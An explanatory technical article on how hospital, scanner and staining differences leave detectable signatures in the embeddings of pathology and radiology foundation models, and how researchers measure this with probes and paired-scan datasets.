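# Site, scanner and staining signatures in the embeddings of medical imaging foundation models

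## How slides and scans become embeddings

Medical imaging foundation models are large neural networks trained on very big collections of medical images, mostly without human labels. Developers reuse the model's encoder for many tasks. It turns an image into an embedding, a vector of several hundred to a few thousand numbers, on which they build diagnostic tools such as a classifier that separates tumor from healthy tissue. Pathology models take microscope images of thin tissue slices, and radiology models take X-ray, CT and MRI scans.

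An embedding also carries traces of how the image was made. Laboratories cut and stain tissue differently, and hospitals use different scanners. These differences are consistent enough that the embeddings of current pathology models reveal a slide's hospital of origin with 88–98% accuracy, as BIFOLD, a machine-learning institute in Berlin, reported in June 2026. A diagnostic tool that relies on these traces may work well at the hospitals that supplied its training data and fail at others.

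### From tissue to slide image

Tissue begins to break down once a surgeon separates it from its blood supply, so the laboratory fixes it first, usually in a formaldehyde solution that forms cross-links between proteins. Dammak, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding (digital) histopathology*, warn that too little fixation corrupts the shape of the cells. Some specimens go into the freezer instead, and Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, note that freezing and formalin each leave artifacts of their own. Fixed tissue then passes through baths of alcohol and xylene, and a technician sets it in a block of paraffin wax. (Pathologists call this last step embedding. It has nothing to do with the embeddings an encoder produces.)

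The technician next cuts sections from the block with a microtome, a precision slicer. Each laboratory chooses its own thickness, usually between 2 and 5 micrometers, but the actual thickness varies with blade wear and the technician's skill. To isolate the effect of thickness, Shah, Polónia and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Tissue Thickness on Computational Quantification of Features*, cut thyroid tissue from 16 patients at eight thicknesses between 0.5 and 10 micrometers, using one technician, one microtome, one staining batch and one scanner. Thicker sections were darker and blurrier, with less distinct edges around the nuclei. The nuclei also measured larger as thickness rose to 4 micrometers, probably because a thicker section more often includes the widest part of a nucleus. Pathologists use nuclear size as a sign of disease, so a difference in microtome settings can look like a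 biological difference.

An unstained section is almost transparent. The standard stain, hematoxylin and eosin (H&E), colors nuclei blue-purple and the surrounding material pink. The exact shade depends on the dye formulation and on how long a slide spends in each bath. Dunn, Brettle and colleagues (2024), in *Quantitative assessment of H&E staining for pathology*, measured dye uptake with a dye-absorbing film stuck to ordinary glass slides and found that it rose linearly with staining time (r = 0.99). They then ran film slides through three staining machines of the same model, in one laboratory, on identical protocols. Uptake still varied by 6–9% (standard deviation as a share of the mean) within one machine at one moment, and by 23–30% over five working days. The film probably exaggerates the variation, since in a side-by-side test its color values scattered by 6–14% while those of real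 liver tissue scattered by 2–4%.

After staining, a thin glass or plastic cover goes over the tissue, sometimes trapping bubbles, and a scanner photographs the slide. Scanners advertised as 40× can record either 0.5 or 0.25 micrometers of tissue per pixel, as Dammak and colleagues point out, and the lens limits the finest visible detail regardless of the pixel count. Some scanners stitch together square photographs of the slide, which can leave seams. Others scan it line by line, which can leave bands. Most laboratories also need to compress the images, because one large slide may exceed 100,000 × 100,000 pixels and 10 gigabytes, and compression leaves further marks.

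Chai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, built a slide set that isolates the effects of staining and scanning. For each of 14 types of soft-tissue tumor and look-alike, they cut serial sections 4 micrometers thick from one tissue block. Thirty British hospital laboratories each stained one section per type using their usual method, and the team scanned the returned slides on three makes of scanner. The resulting 1,243 images differ in stain and scanner, but the tissue within each type is nearly the same.

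### X-ray, CT and MRI

In radiology, the hardware and its settings affect the image much as staining does in pathology. An X-ray system has a generator and a detector. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) explain in *Pulmonary abnormality screening on chest x-rays from different machine specifications* that digital radiography detectors typically give better images than older computed radiography detectors at the same dose, and that mobile units produce noisier images than fixed ones because their generators have less power. The generator's voltage also changes the contrast.

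CT computes cross-sections from many X-ray measurements, using a filter called the reconstruction kernel. A "hard" kernel gives sharp but noisy images, useful for lung and bone, and a "soft" kernel gives smoother ones. *Multipath cycleGAN for harmonization of paired and unpaired low‐dose lung computed tomography* lists emphysema scores and coronary calcium among the measurements that shift with the kernel. Dose and slice thickness also matter. *Why Radiomics Rarely Reaches the Clinic* (Pozzi, D'Argenzio and colleagues, 2026) reviews an experiment with 93 handcrafted image features on five CT systems. On repeat scans with the same system, 97.1% of the features were repeatable. Between systems, the mean intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement with a maximum of 1, was 0.157, and no feature exceeded 0.90. Embeddings are learned rather than handcrafted, but they are computed from the same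 pixels.

MRI scans vary with the strength of the magnet, the sequence (the timed pattern of radio pulses and magnetic gradients), the receiver coils and the vendor's reconstruction software. These differences affect some measurements more than others. *The efficacy of multisite MRI scanners for total brain volume measurements* found high agreement on whole-brain volumes between two systems that differed in field strength, vendor and sequence, but biases of up to 36% in some small deep structures. *Cross-vendor reliability of functional and structural brain connectivity in a travelling cohort* compared scans of the same volunteers from a Siemens and a Philips scanner. The scanner accounted for 11.8% of the variance in functional connectivity, the degree to which activity in different brain regions rises and falls together.

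### Pretraining without labels

A whole-slide image is too large for a neural network to process at once, so software discards the empty background and cuts the rest into tiles, commonly 224 or 256 pixels wide. The encoder is usually a vision transformer, a network that splits each tile into small patches and passes information between every pair of patches.

Expert labels are scarce and expensive. Developers therefore train encoders by self-supervised learning, which *Foundation Models in Medical Imaging* (2025), a review of more than 150 studies, defines as drawing the training signal from the structure of the data itself. The most common family of methods goes by the name DINO. *Deep Learning From Routine Histology Improves Risk Stratification for Biochemical Recurrence* (2026) spells out the procedure for prostate tissue. From one 256-pixel tile the software makes two large crops of 224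 pixels and eight small crops of 96 pixels, with random alterations. Two networks process them: a student receives all ten crops, a teacher only the two large ones. Each network converts a crop into a probability distribution over K categories, which have no names and no preset meaning. Training then reduces the cross-entropy

$$L = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_t(k)\,\log p_s(k),$$

where $p_t$ is the teacher's distribution for one crop and $p_s$ the student's for another crop of the same tile. Only the student learns directly from this loss. The teacher's weights follow as a slow running average of the student's. The loss falls when the student picks up on whatever the crops of one tile have in common. Afterwards the developers throw away the layer that produces the categories, and the vector beneath it serves as the embedding. No diagnosis enters at any point, and no hospital name either.

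*DINOv2* (Oquab, Darcet and colleagues, 2023), from Meta AI, scaled this up on curated photographs from diverse sources. It adds a second exercise, in which the student must fill in hidden patches. The stated aim was to produce features that work across tasks without further training of the encoder. Meta's successor, *DINOv3* (2025), has the same aim but uses a larger network and more data. *UltraBench 2* (2026) reports 7 billion parameters and 1.689 billion images from public Instagram posts for DINOv3.

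Pathology groups took over the DINOv2 recipe and replaced the photographs with tissue tiles. The table shows the encoders that most robustness studies test, with specifications from *DaX* (2026) and from Kömen, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *Do Histopathological Foundation Models Eliminate Batch Effects?*

| Encoder | Maker | Method | Pretraining data | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon | Owkin | iBOT (a forerunner of DINOv2) | 6,000 slides | 86 million |
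| Phikon-v2 | Owkin | DINOv2 | 60,000 slides | 304 million |
| UNI | Mahmood Lab, Harvard Medical School | DINOv2 | 100,000 slides | 304 million |
| UNI2 | Mahmood Lab | DINOv2 | 350,000 slides | 632 million |
| Virchow | Paige | DINOv2 | 1.5 million slides | 632 million |
| Prov-GigaPath | Microsoft Research, Providence, University of Washington | DINOv2 | 171,189 slides | 1.1 billion |
| H-optimus-1 | Bioptimus | DINOv2 | 1 million slides | 1.1 billion |
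| CONCH | Mahmood Lab | CoCa (images with captions) | 1.17 million image–caption pairs | 90 million |

Unlike the other encoders, CONCH is a vision-language model, which learns to match tissue images with written descriptions. Embeddings range in length from 768 numbers for Phikon to 1,536 for Prov-GigaPath. *Towards Cellular-Scale Interpretability in Pathology Foundation Models for Biomarker Assessment* (2025) reports that UNI was trained on private slides and Phikon-v2 on more than 100 public cohorts. A test on public data may therefore contain images that Phikon-v2 was trained on.

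### What sits on top of a frozen encoder

Most pathology tools keep the encoder frozen, meaning that its weights don't change after pretraining. A developer can then compute the embedding of each tissue tile once, store it, and train any number of small classifiers on the stored embeddings with little further computation. This is useful because each slide can contain thousands of tiles. In the slides that Kömen and colleagues prepared, the average per slide ranged from about 2,500 to 11,300 depending on the source. The alternative, fine-tuning, continues training some or all of the encoder on the new task. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 705 studies and found no consistent ranking between frozen use and the various degrees of fine-tuning.

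For a question about a single tile, a linear classifier on the embedding is often enough. A diagnosis concerns the whole slide, however, and most tiles on a cancer slide may be healthy. The usual answer is attention-based multiple instance learning: a small network, the aggregator, gives each tile embedding $x_i$ a weight $\alpha_i$ and forms the sum

$$z = \sum_i \alpha_i x_i,$$

which a final layer turns into a diagnosis. In *A Clinical-grade Universal Foundation Model for Intraoperative Pathology* (2025), for example, the developers trained only the aggregator and one classification layer.

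Slide-level encoders such as TITAN (Mahmood Lab) and PRISM (Paige) come with a pretrained aggregator and output one vector per slide. Chai and colleagues fitted a plain logistic regression to these vectors. Slide-level encoders still take tile embeddings as input, and *MOSAIC* (2026) pairs each one with the tile encoder it requires, which for TITAN is CONCH v1.5. Any information about the laboratory in the tile embeddings is therefore available to the slide encoder.

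### Public image collections

The field relies heavily on The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), which has over 20,000 digital slides from 24 tumor types, by Howard and colleagues' count. *Biased data, biased AI* examined 8,579 TCGA slides and reports that they came from more than 140 institutions. CAMELYON16 has 400 lymph node slides from women with breast cancer at two Dutch hospitals, Radboud University Medical Center and University Medical Center Utrecht. Some of the slides have outlines around the metastases. A follow-up, CAMELYON17, covers five Dutch centers. The counterpart in brain imaging is the Autism Brain Imaging Data Exchange (ABIDE), which pools MRI scans of people with autism and comparison volunteers from many research sites.

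### Site signatures, batch effects and shortcuts

A site is the hospital, laboratory or biobank that an image comes from. Sites differ in their patients as well as their equipment and protocols. In TCGA's breast cancer slides, Howard and colleagues found that ancestry, hormone receptor status and three-year disease progression all differed significantly between sites. The site signature is any information in an image or embedding that can identify the site, whatever the cause. A batch effect is more specifically a systematic technical difference between groups of samples that different people or machines processed separately. An older patient population may therefore contribute to the site signature, but it is not a batch effect in the way that a laboratory's heavy use of eosin is. Usage varies, and Kömen and colleagues use "batch effect" mainly when the signature correlates with the label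 that a tool should predict.

That correlation creates a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not the disease itself. Howard and colleagues use the well-known example of an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background of the wolf pictures.

Suppose 900 of the 1,000 tiles from hospital A, a cancer center, show tumor, and 100 of the 1,000 tiles from hospital B do. A rule that labels tiles with hospital A's pink shade as tumor and all others as tumor-free gets 1,800 of the 2,000 tiles right, or 90%, without using any information about the cells. It also scores about 90% if the developers test it on a random tenth of the tiles, because those have about the same mix. If the two hospitals' tumor rates later swap, the rule's accuracy drops to 10%.

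A classifier won't necessarily adopt that rule, so it helps to separate two properties. An attribute is decodable if a linear probe, a linear classifier trained for the purpose, can predict it from the embedding. A diagnostic tool uses the attribute if the tool's output changes when the attribute changes and the tissue stays the same. If both hospitals had sent half tumor and half healthy tissue, the pink shade would be just as decodable, but it would not help the classifier separate tumor from healthy tissue during training. *Do Center Biases Propagate?* (2026) measures the two properties in separate experiments. The first measures how strongly slide embeddings group by medical center, and the second measures how far the accuracy of slide classifiers falls as the correlation between center and diagnosis grows.

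## How scanner and stain differences enter the embedding

Any trace of a hospital or scanner in an embedding comes only from the pixels. An encoder tends to keep such a trace if it helps with the training objective, which for most pathology encoders is DINO's task of matching crops from the same tile.

### What the pretraining objective rewards

All the crops of a tile come from one slide, which one laboratory stained and one scanner scanned, so they share a shade of pink, a degree of sharpness and a pattern of compression marks as well as the tissue. The student network can use any of these to match the teacher's output. It could also make the crops agree by giving every tile the same output, but training methods have safeguards against that, so the outputs need to differ between tiles. Shade can easily supply that difference because it is constant within a tile but varies between tiles.

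The size of this reward is easiest to calculate for contrastive learning, an older family of self-supervised methods. The network receives one crop and must find the other crop of the same tile among $N$ candidates. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the right one, so guessing evenly costs $\ln N$. Now suppose the tiles come in equal numbers from $S$ scanners, and the network can recognize the scanner but nothing else. It can rule out every candidate from the other scanners, and the loss falls to

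$$\ln\frac{N}{S} = \ln N - \ln S.$$

With 1,000 candidates and five scanners, the loss drops from 6.9 to 5.3 before the network has used any information about the tissue.

The usual remedy is augmentation, the random alteration of each crop. If the software changes the hue of every crop independently and by enough, the hue of one crop no longer predicts the hue of another, and encoding it no longer helps the student. The right amount is hard to choose. Ochi, Komura and colleagues (2024), in *Registered multi-device/staining histology image dataset for domain-agnostic machine learning models*, point out that small color changes do little for robustness, while large ones produce unnatural colors and can make the model worse. Color also carries information about the tissue, since hematoxylin makes nuclei stand out. The standard DINO recipe also blurs some crops, which makes sharpness a weaker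 cue, but it doesn't recompress them, so the compression marks stay.

That recipe was developed on ordinary photographs. *Learning Representations with Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning for Histopathology Applications* (Stacke, Unger and colleagues, 2021) had already found that contrastive training behaves differently on tissue images and needs different augmentation settings.

An early experiment supports this account. In *Mind the Gap*, Wilm, Fragoso and colleagues (2022) scanned 44 skin tumor samples from dogs on five scanners. They then pretrained a small network to give similar embeddings to patches of the same tissue from three of the scanners. The distance between embeddings from different scanners fell steadily during training, even for the two scanners left out, but tumor segmentation improved only slightly. *Stain-invariant self supervised learning for histopathology image analysis*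 (2022) applied a similar idea to color, with a loss that pulls together the embeddings of an image and its recolored versions. Researchers now apply the same idea to large encoders by fine-tuning them on matched tiles.

### Why stain and scanner leave different traces

Staining changes how much light the tissue absorbs, and scanning changes how the remaining light becomes a digital image. To a first approximation, the light that reaches the scanner in color channel $c$ is

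$$I_c = B_c\, e^{-(H a_c + E b_c)},$$

where $B_c$ is the brightness of the lamp, $H$ and $E$ are the amounts of hematoxylin and eosin at that point of the slide, and $a_c$ and $b_c$ measure how strongly each dye absorbs that color. A different staining protocol changes $H$ and $E$. Because the dyes bind to different structures, the size of the change depends on the tissue. A longer hematoxylin bath darkens a tile packed with lymphocytes much more than a tile of fat.

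Besides resolution and compression, scanners differ in color response and image post-processing, according to *Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts Undermine the Robustness of Pathology Foundation Models* (Thiringer, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026). A scanner applies much the same processing to every tile, whatever the tissue. The effect still depends somewhat on the tile's content, since a blurrier lens removes more detail from a tile full of small nuclei than from an almost empty one. Even so, a change of scanner should shift embeddings more uniformly than a change of stain.

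### Datasets that isolate staining and scanning

Changing the scanner can make a model much less accurate. *Quantifying the Scanner-Induced Domain Gap in Mitosis Detection* (Aubreville, 2021) trained detectors of dividing cells on breast cancer images from one Dutch hospital. The mean F1 score, which penalizes missed cells and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, was 0.68 on images from the training scanner and 0.36 on images from other scanners. However, each scanner had imaged different patients, so the study could not compare images of the same cell from different scanners, as newer datasets allow.

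PLISM, which Ochi and colleagues built at the University of Tokyo, varies both stain and scanner. Its slides are tissue microarrays, which hold small samples from many tissue blocks side by side, and they cover 46 human tissue types. The team tried 64 staining conditions and selected 13. For each of six kinds of hematoxylin solution, they took the conditions with the most and the least contrast between the two dyes, then added their laboratory's routine stain. They imaged all 13 slides on seven scanners from Hamamatsu, Leica and Philips, giving 91 combinations of stain and scanner.

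The original PLISM release has 3,417 groups of aligned image patches. Most work on foundation models uses a later version from the company Owkin, which realigned the slides and cut each into the same 16,278 tiles. Its dataset card, *PLISM dataset*, lists 1,481,298 tiles, each 224 pixels wide at 0.5 micrometers per pixel.

All seven scanners imaged the same physical slide for each stain, so matching tiles from different scanners show the same cells. But a laboratory can't stain one section in 13 ways, so the Tokyo team cut serial sections from the block and stained one per condition. Adjacent sections have the same tissue type and similar architecture but different cells. In the original release, matching features on two sections lay a median of 43 micrometers apart after alignment. An Owkin tile is 112 micrometers wide, so an error of that size would shift its contents by more than a third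 of the tile's width, although Owkin's own alignment may be tighter.

Two of the 13 stains are also extreme, because the slides spent about 24 hours in hematoxylin. Ochi and colleagues included these stains to widen the color range but say such long exposure is impractical in a clinic. *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation in computational pathology* (2026) excludes both stains as unrealistically intense.

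Ochi and colleagues also used an analysis of variance to measure which factor changes the colors more. The analysis gives each factor a sum of squares, which is larger when the factor accounts for more of the variation.

| Color property | Device | Stain |
|---|---|---|
| Hue | 947.5 | 332.7 |
| Saturation | 165.7 | 360.3 |
| Brightness | 120.7 | 318.9 |

The devices in this analysis included six smartphones attached to a microscope. The smartphones differed in hue from the slide scanners more than the scanners differed from one another, so the first row probably overstates the effect of changing scanners. The other two rows suggest that staining mainly affects how strong and dark the colors are.

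*SCORPION* (Ryu, Song and colleagues, 2025) imaged 48 stained slides on five scanners from Leica, Roche, 3DHistech and Philips. It took ten regions from each slide, each 800 micrometers wide, for a total of 480 tissue samples and 2,400 images. The five images of each sample show exactly the same cells, so only the scanner varies.

Such pairs are useful because differences between tissues can hide a consistent scanner effect in a plot of the features. In the same paper, Ryu and colleagues computed features for all 2,400 images with a network trained on ordinary photographs. When they plotted these features by scanner, the scanners overlapped heavily. They then removed the tissue's own contribution by subtracting from each image's features those of the same region on one reference scanner, the Leica AT2, and the scanners separated clearly.

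Scanner differences also affect the embeddings of encoders trained on pathology images. Thiringer and colleagues scanned 384 breast cancer slides from a Stockholm hospital on five devices and tested 13 pathology models alongside a network trained on photographs. In most of these models, changing the scanner distorted the overall arrangement of the embeddings and changed which ones were nearest to each other.

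### A nearly constant offset between scanners

Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, looked at the form this distortion takes. They used H-optimus-0, the predecessor of H-optimus-1, and 225 colorectal cancer tiles from PLISM, all with the same stain. For each scanner they plotted the tile embeddings in two dimensions with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the data vary most. The seven clouds of points had a similar shape, with the tiles in similar relative positions, and differed mainly in where they lay. In symbols, the embedding of tile $i$ on scanner $q$ was close to

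$$z_{q,i} \approx z_{0,i} + b_q,$$

where $z_{0,i}$ is the embedding of the same tile on a reference scanner and the offset $b_q$ depends on the scanner but not on the tile.

If this held exactly, scanner differences would be easy to correct without changing the encoder. A developer could estimate $b_q$ as the average difference between the embeddings of a few paired rescans, then subtract it from every new embedding from scanner $q$. Without this correction, a linear classifier that scores a tile as $w \cdot z + c$ would add $w \cdot b_q$ to the score of every tile from that scanner. The tiles would keep their order, but more or fewer of them would cross the threshold for a positive result. Thiringer and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their slide-level predictions, where the ranking of patients stayed largely stable across scanners while the predicted probabilities shifted.

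However, the plot is limited evidence for an exact offset. It covers one encoder, one stain and one tissue, and shows only two of the embedding's 1,536 dimensions. Clouds that look identical in those two dimensions may differ in the others.

### Matching the same tissue at each depth of the network

Filiot and colleagues therefore ran a second test, on SCORPION. A vision transformer processes a tile in a series of blocks, each working on the output of the one before. The team extracted the tile's features after different blocks and checked whether those features could be used to find the same piece of tissue in the other scanners' images.

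The task was deliberately hard. Each SCORPION image was split into a grid of 16 tiles, and the wrong candidates for a query included the other 15 tiles of its own grid and all tiles from other slides. Neighboring tiles often look nearly identical, so if the features depend heavily on the scanner, a neighbor from the query's own scanner will rank above the correct tile from another scanner.

The score is mean average precision. For each query, the software ranks all candidates by similarity. At each correct match, it calculates the share of candidates so far that are correct, then it averages those shares. If there are four correct matches and they take the first four places, the result is 1. If a wrong tile ranks first and the four matches take the next four places, the result is the average of 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and 4/5, or about 0.68.

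In the original H-optimus-0, matching across scanners became reliable only in the last few blocks, with a score of about 0.91 at the final block. After fine-tuning, the model reached comparable scores roughly eight blocks earlier and finished at about 0.99. Filiot and colleagues infer that scanner information persists deep into the network, and that statistical corrections to the final embedding can reduce the shift but not fully remove it.

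The inference is plausible, but the 0.91 doesn't prove it. If scanner differences persist through most of the blocks, the network can combine them with information about the tissue at many points, and the result would vary from tile to tile. But a constant offset would also lower the score, because it moves the correct matches on other scanners away from the query and leaves the wrong candidates on the query's own scanner where they are. Subtracting the offset and measuring how much of the difference is left would be a more direct test.

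Hou and Huang (2026), in *One-Slide Calibration of Pathology Foundation Models*, made such a measurement for two smaller encoders, Prost40M and DistillPath. They estimated each scanner's average shift on some SCORPION slides and subtracted it on others. The mean distance between a region's embedding and its counterpart on the reference scanner fell from 18.65 to 11.33 (39%) for Prost40M and from 17.55 to 13.81 (21%) for DistillPath. If the offset were constant, the distance would have fallen almost to zero. Some of the remainder may come from small errors in alignment or focus, but part of it varies systematically between slides. Hou and Huang could predict a region's shift better from other regions of the same slide than from regions of a different slide on the same scanner. A constant offset is therefore at best a partial description of a scanner's effect on an embedding, though H-optimus-0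 may come closer to it than these two encoders.

### Retrieval across scanners and across stains

*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026), which introduces the fine-tuning method SPECTRA, compares the effects of stain and scanner on PLISM. Given a tile from one combination of stain and scanner, the task is to find the tile showing the same location among 256 candidates from another combination. Random guessing would succeed 0.4% of the time. Only the scanner differs in 73 pairs of combinations, and only the stain differs in 171. The table gives the share of queries for which the matching tile ranked first, before any fine-tuning. Virchow2 is Virchow's successor, and Midnight-12k and OpenMidnight come from projects to train good encoders with much less data or money.

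| Encoder | Different scanner, same stain | Different stain, same scanner |
|---|---|---|
| H-optimus-0 | 97.8% | 83.0% |
| UNI2 | 93.9% | 76.1% |
| OpenMidnight 1.1 | 86.8% | 68.2% |
| Phikon-v2 | 85.8% | 69.6% |
| Virchow2 | 85.4% | 69.6% |
| Virchow | 75.8% | 59.7% |
| Midnight-12k | 75.2% | 56.0% |

Every encoder does 15 to 19 percentage points worse across stains than across scanners. This fits the expectation that a stain change, which depends on the tissue, disturbs the embedding less uniformly than a scanner change does.

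However, the gap overstates the effect of staining by an unknown amount. Tiles with different stains come from adjacent sections, so even an encoder with no sensitivity to stain would make some mistakes. Comparing two adjacent sections with the same stain would measure this error, but PLISM has only one section per stain. The overnight hematoxylin stains also make the task harder, and they appear in 46 of the 171 stain pairs, going by the combinations the test uses.

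In slides from ordinary hospital practice, the scanner can matter more than the stain. Filiot and colleagues plotted Phikon-v2 embeddings of lymph node tiles from the five Dutch hospitals in the CAMELYON collections. Tiles from the three hospitals that used the same 3DHistech scanner model formed a single cluster. The other two hospitals used a Hamamatsu and a Philips scanner, and the tiles from each formed a separate cluster. Staining presumably varied among the first three hospitals, but too little to separate them in the plot. Ochi and colleagues chose their stains to be as diverse as possible, and the routine stains of hospitals in one country are probably much more alike.

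## Predicting the hospital and scanner from a frozen pathology embedding

Researchers check an encoder for a site signature by training a small classifier to predict the site from the encoder's embeddings. The main difficulty is choosing the images, because with a poor choice the classifier can predict the site even if the embeddings contain no trace of stain or scanner.

### Choosing and balancing the images

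If one hospital supplies lung slides and another supplies breast slides, a classifier can separate the hospitals by recognizing the organ. Kömen and colleagues therefore kept organ and disease the same across sites. Their TCGA set contains only squamous cell carcinoma of the lung, with one slide from each of 210 patients at five sites: the Mayo Clinic, the International Genomics Consortium, Indivumed, the Prince Charles Hospital and Asterand Bioscience. Their other set, CAMELYON16, also has the same organ and disease at both hospitals.

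This kind of matching leaves some differences between patients. Of the 38 Indivumed patients, 11 had stage IIIB cancer, compared with 3 of the 172 patients from the other four sites. Signs of advanced disease could therefore help a classifier identify Indivumed patients, though this would apply to less than a third of them. Kömen and colleagues acknowledge that unknown biological differences may account for part of the signature.

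The sites also need to contribute similar numbers of tiles, or a classifier can score well by favoring the largest site. Kömen and colleagues drew about 50,000 tiles per site, divided evenly among its slides, so each of Asterand's 50 slides contributed 1,000 tiles.

Another option is to include several diseases and collect each from several sites. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen, 2025) used five cancer types and five TCGA centers, with 10 slides for each of the 20 available combinations and 10 tiles per slide, for a total of 2,000 tiles. Three of the centers lacked one or two of the cancer types, so cancer type carries some information about the center, but too little to matter. The best guess of the center from cancer type alone is right for 25% of the tiles, the same as guessing Asterand every time.

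### Keeping each patient on one side of the split

The next step is to divide the images into a training set and a test set. All tiles from one patient must go into the same set, because they have much more in common than their site.

Suppose five sites prepare their slides in the same way, but each slide has its own random shade. The embeddings then contain no site signature. If a researcher randomly assigns 70% of the tiles to the training set, it will contain most tiles from every slide. The nearest neighbor of a test tile will usually be another tile from the same slide, which has the correct site label. The measured accuracy therefore approaches 100%, whereas a split by patient would give about 20%, the rate for guessing among five sites.

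Overlap of this kind also inflates the scores of diagnostic classifiers. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*, Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026) tested tumor classifiers on 12 pathology encoders and two older networks. They clustered similar embeddings and put each whole cluster into either the training or the test set, so that the two sets looked different. AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a random tumor tile above a random healthy one. Compared with a random split, the mean AUC fell by 0.02 on a colorectal dataset but by 0.23 on PanNuke, where patients and slides overlap between the sets. They attribute the large drop to that overlap, but some of it may occur because their clustering also makes the test images less familiar in general.

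Kömen and colleagues assigned 60% of patients to training, 10% to validation (for choosing the best version of the classifier) and 30% to testing. *Biased data, biased AI* instead put all slides from the 619 patients with more than one slide into the training set.

A site probe needs every site in both the training and test sets, since a classifier can't predict a hospital that was absent from its training data. For a diagnostic tool, Howard and colleagues recommend keeping each site entirely in one set, so that recognizing the site can't improve the tool's test results.

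### What each classifier reveals

Kömen and colleagues trained three kinds of classifier on the same embeddings. The nearest-centroid classifier averages the embeddings of each site and assigns a new tile to the site with the closest average. The nearest-neighbor classifier finds the five most similar training tiles and picks their most common site. The linear probe learns one weight per embedding coordinate for each site and picks the site with the highest weighted sum.

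The nearest-centroid and nearest-neighbor classifiers use distances between whole embeddings, so they do well only if the site has a large effect on those distances compared with the tissue. A linear probe can also detect a faint signature, because it can weight a few informative coordinates heavily and cancel out the variation in others.

A small example shows how far the results can diverge. Suppose two coordinates of an embedding are

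$$(t + s,\; t),$$

where $t$ depends on the tissue and has a standard deviation of 10, and $s$ is +1 for hospital A and −1 for hospital B. Several hundred other coordinates vary with the tissue alone. The averages of the two hospitals lie only 2 apart, along a coordinate where tissue spreads the tiles much more widely, so the nearest-centroid classifier is right about 54% of the time. The nearest neighbors of a tile depend almost entirely on its tissue, so that classifier does little better than a coin toss. A linear probe can subtract the second coordinate from the first, which leaves exactly $s$, and it identifies the hospital every time.

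High accuracy from a linear probe shows that site information is present in the embedding. The probe can easily detect even a small constant offset between scanners if differences in tissue cause little variation in the same direction. High accuracy from nearest neighbors also shows that the site strongly affects which tiles lie close together. The robustness index compares this effect with that of biology.

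### Chance and shuffled labels

When hospitals are equally represented, random guessing is right 50% of the time for two hospitals and 20% for five. Shuffling the labels and repeating the whole procedure gives a safer baseline, because the evaluation itself can be biased.

*What Carries the Signal in Pathology Foundation-Model Atlases?* (Ndubuisi, 2026) gives an example from a different task, predicting the activity of four groups of genes from the embeddings of 285 breast cancer patients. The score was a rank correlation, which should be 0 for a model with no information, but it averaged −0.07 with shuffled labels. A slightly negative value is expected here because an uninformed model predicts the average of its training patients, and that average is lower when the held-out patients have high values.

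The number of shuffles also limits how small the p-value can be. With 200 shuffles, the minimum is 1/201, or about 0.005, and all 44 combinations of encoder and gene group tied at that value. Ndubuisi then used 10,000 shuffles, which lowers the minimum to about 0.0001.

For a site probe, it is best to shuffle the labels between patients, so that all tiles from one patient share a label. If a patient's tiles have leaked into both the training and test sets, the classifier can learn which random label each patient has, and its above-chance accuracy on the shuffled data reveals the leak. Shuffling labels tile by tile removes the link between a patient's tiles, so accuracy stays at chance even when the split is faulty.

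Beating the shuffled baseline doesn't show where a probe's information comes from. For the basal gene group, Ndubuisi found that the proportions of carcinoma, stroma and dead tissue on a slide gave a correlation of 0.469, almost as high as the embedding's 0.493. A similar comparison would be useful for site probes. If tissue proportions alone identified the hospital nearly as well as the embedding did, the hospitals would probably differ in their specimens as well as in their equipment. Radiology researchers also run probes on untrained networks and raw images to find out how much pretraining contributes.

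### Hospital prediction from 2021 to 2026

Howard and colleagues showed in 2021 that networks could be trained to identify the submitting site of TCGA slides. *Biased data, biased AI* (2023) then used features from two networks trained for other tasks, one to classify ordinary photographs and the other to classify cancer subtypes. A small network with two hidden layers could predict the site from either set of features. Such a network is more flexible than a linear probe, so its success is weaker evidence that the site information is easily accessible.

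In 2024, Kömen and colleagues applied their three classifiers to nine pathology encoders, from small early networks to UNI, Virchow and Prov-GigaPath. The table gives the accuracy that most encoders reached or exceeded.

| Classifier | Five TCGA lung sites (chance 20%) | Two CAMELYON16 hospitals (chance 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest centroid and nearest neighbors | over 75% | over 90% |
| Linear probe | over 90% | almost 100% |

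Stain normalization lowered these figures but left them well above chance.

Newer encoders, which were trained on more data and did better on diagnostic tasks, generally had stronger site signatures. Virchow was a partial exception because its signature was less dominant. The two distance-based classifiers extracted less site information from it than from UNI, Prov-GigaPath or Phikon, although a linear probe could still extract plenty.

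Kömen and colleagues repeated the nearest-neighbor test on only the leading principal components of the TCGA embeddings to see how the site information is distributed. For UNI and Phikon, 10 components gave almost the same accuracy as the full embedding. Virchow and an older encoder, CTransPath, needed 20 to 30. Many of the leading components also separated the sites well individually. The signature is therefore easy to find, but it is difficult to isolate because it is spread over several directions that also describe much of the variation between tiles.

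These results come from small datasets already known to have strong batch effects. The TCGA test set had about 75,000 tiles but only about 63 patients, so a few unusual slides could shift the accuracy by several percentage points. That uncertainty is small compared with the gap between 20% and 90%, but it makes close comparisons between encoders unreliable.

de Jong and colleagues measured how well logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, could predict both the center and the cancer type. Their results, updated in January 2025, cover the ten encoders below and SRA, a smaller network built for robustness.

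| Encoder | Medical center | Cancer type |
|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 0.993 | 0.830 |
| Phikon | 0.987 | 0.829 |
| EXAONEPath | 0.987 | 0.808 |
| UNI2 | 0.960 | 0.754 |
| Virchow2 | 0.957 | 0.786 |
| UNI | 0.956 | 0.713 |
| H-optimus-0 | 0.948 | 0.767 |
| Prov-GigaPath | 0.934 | 0.711 |
| Hibou-B | 0.933 | 0.689 |
| Virchow | 0.932 | 0.727 |
| SRA | 0.692 | 0.486 |

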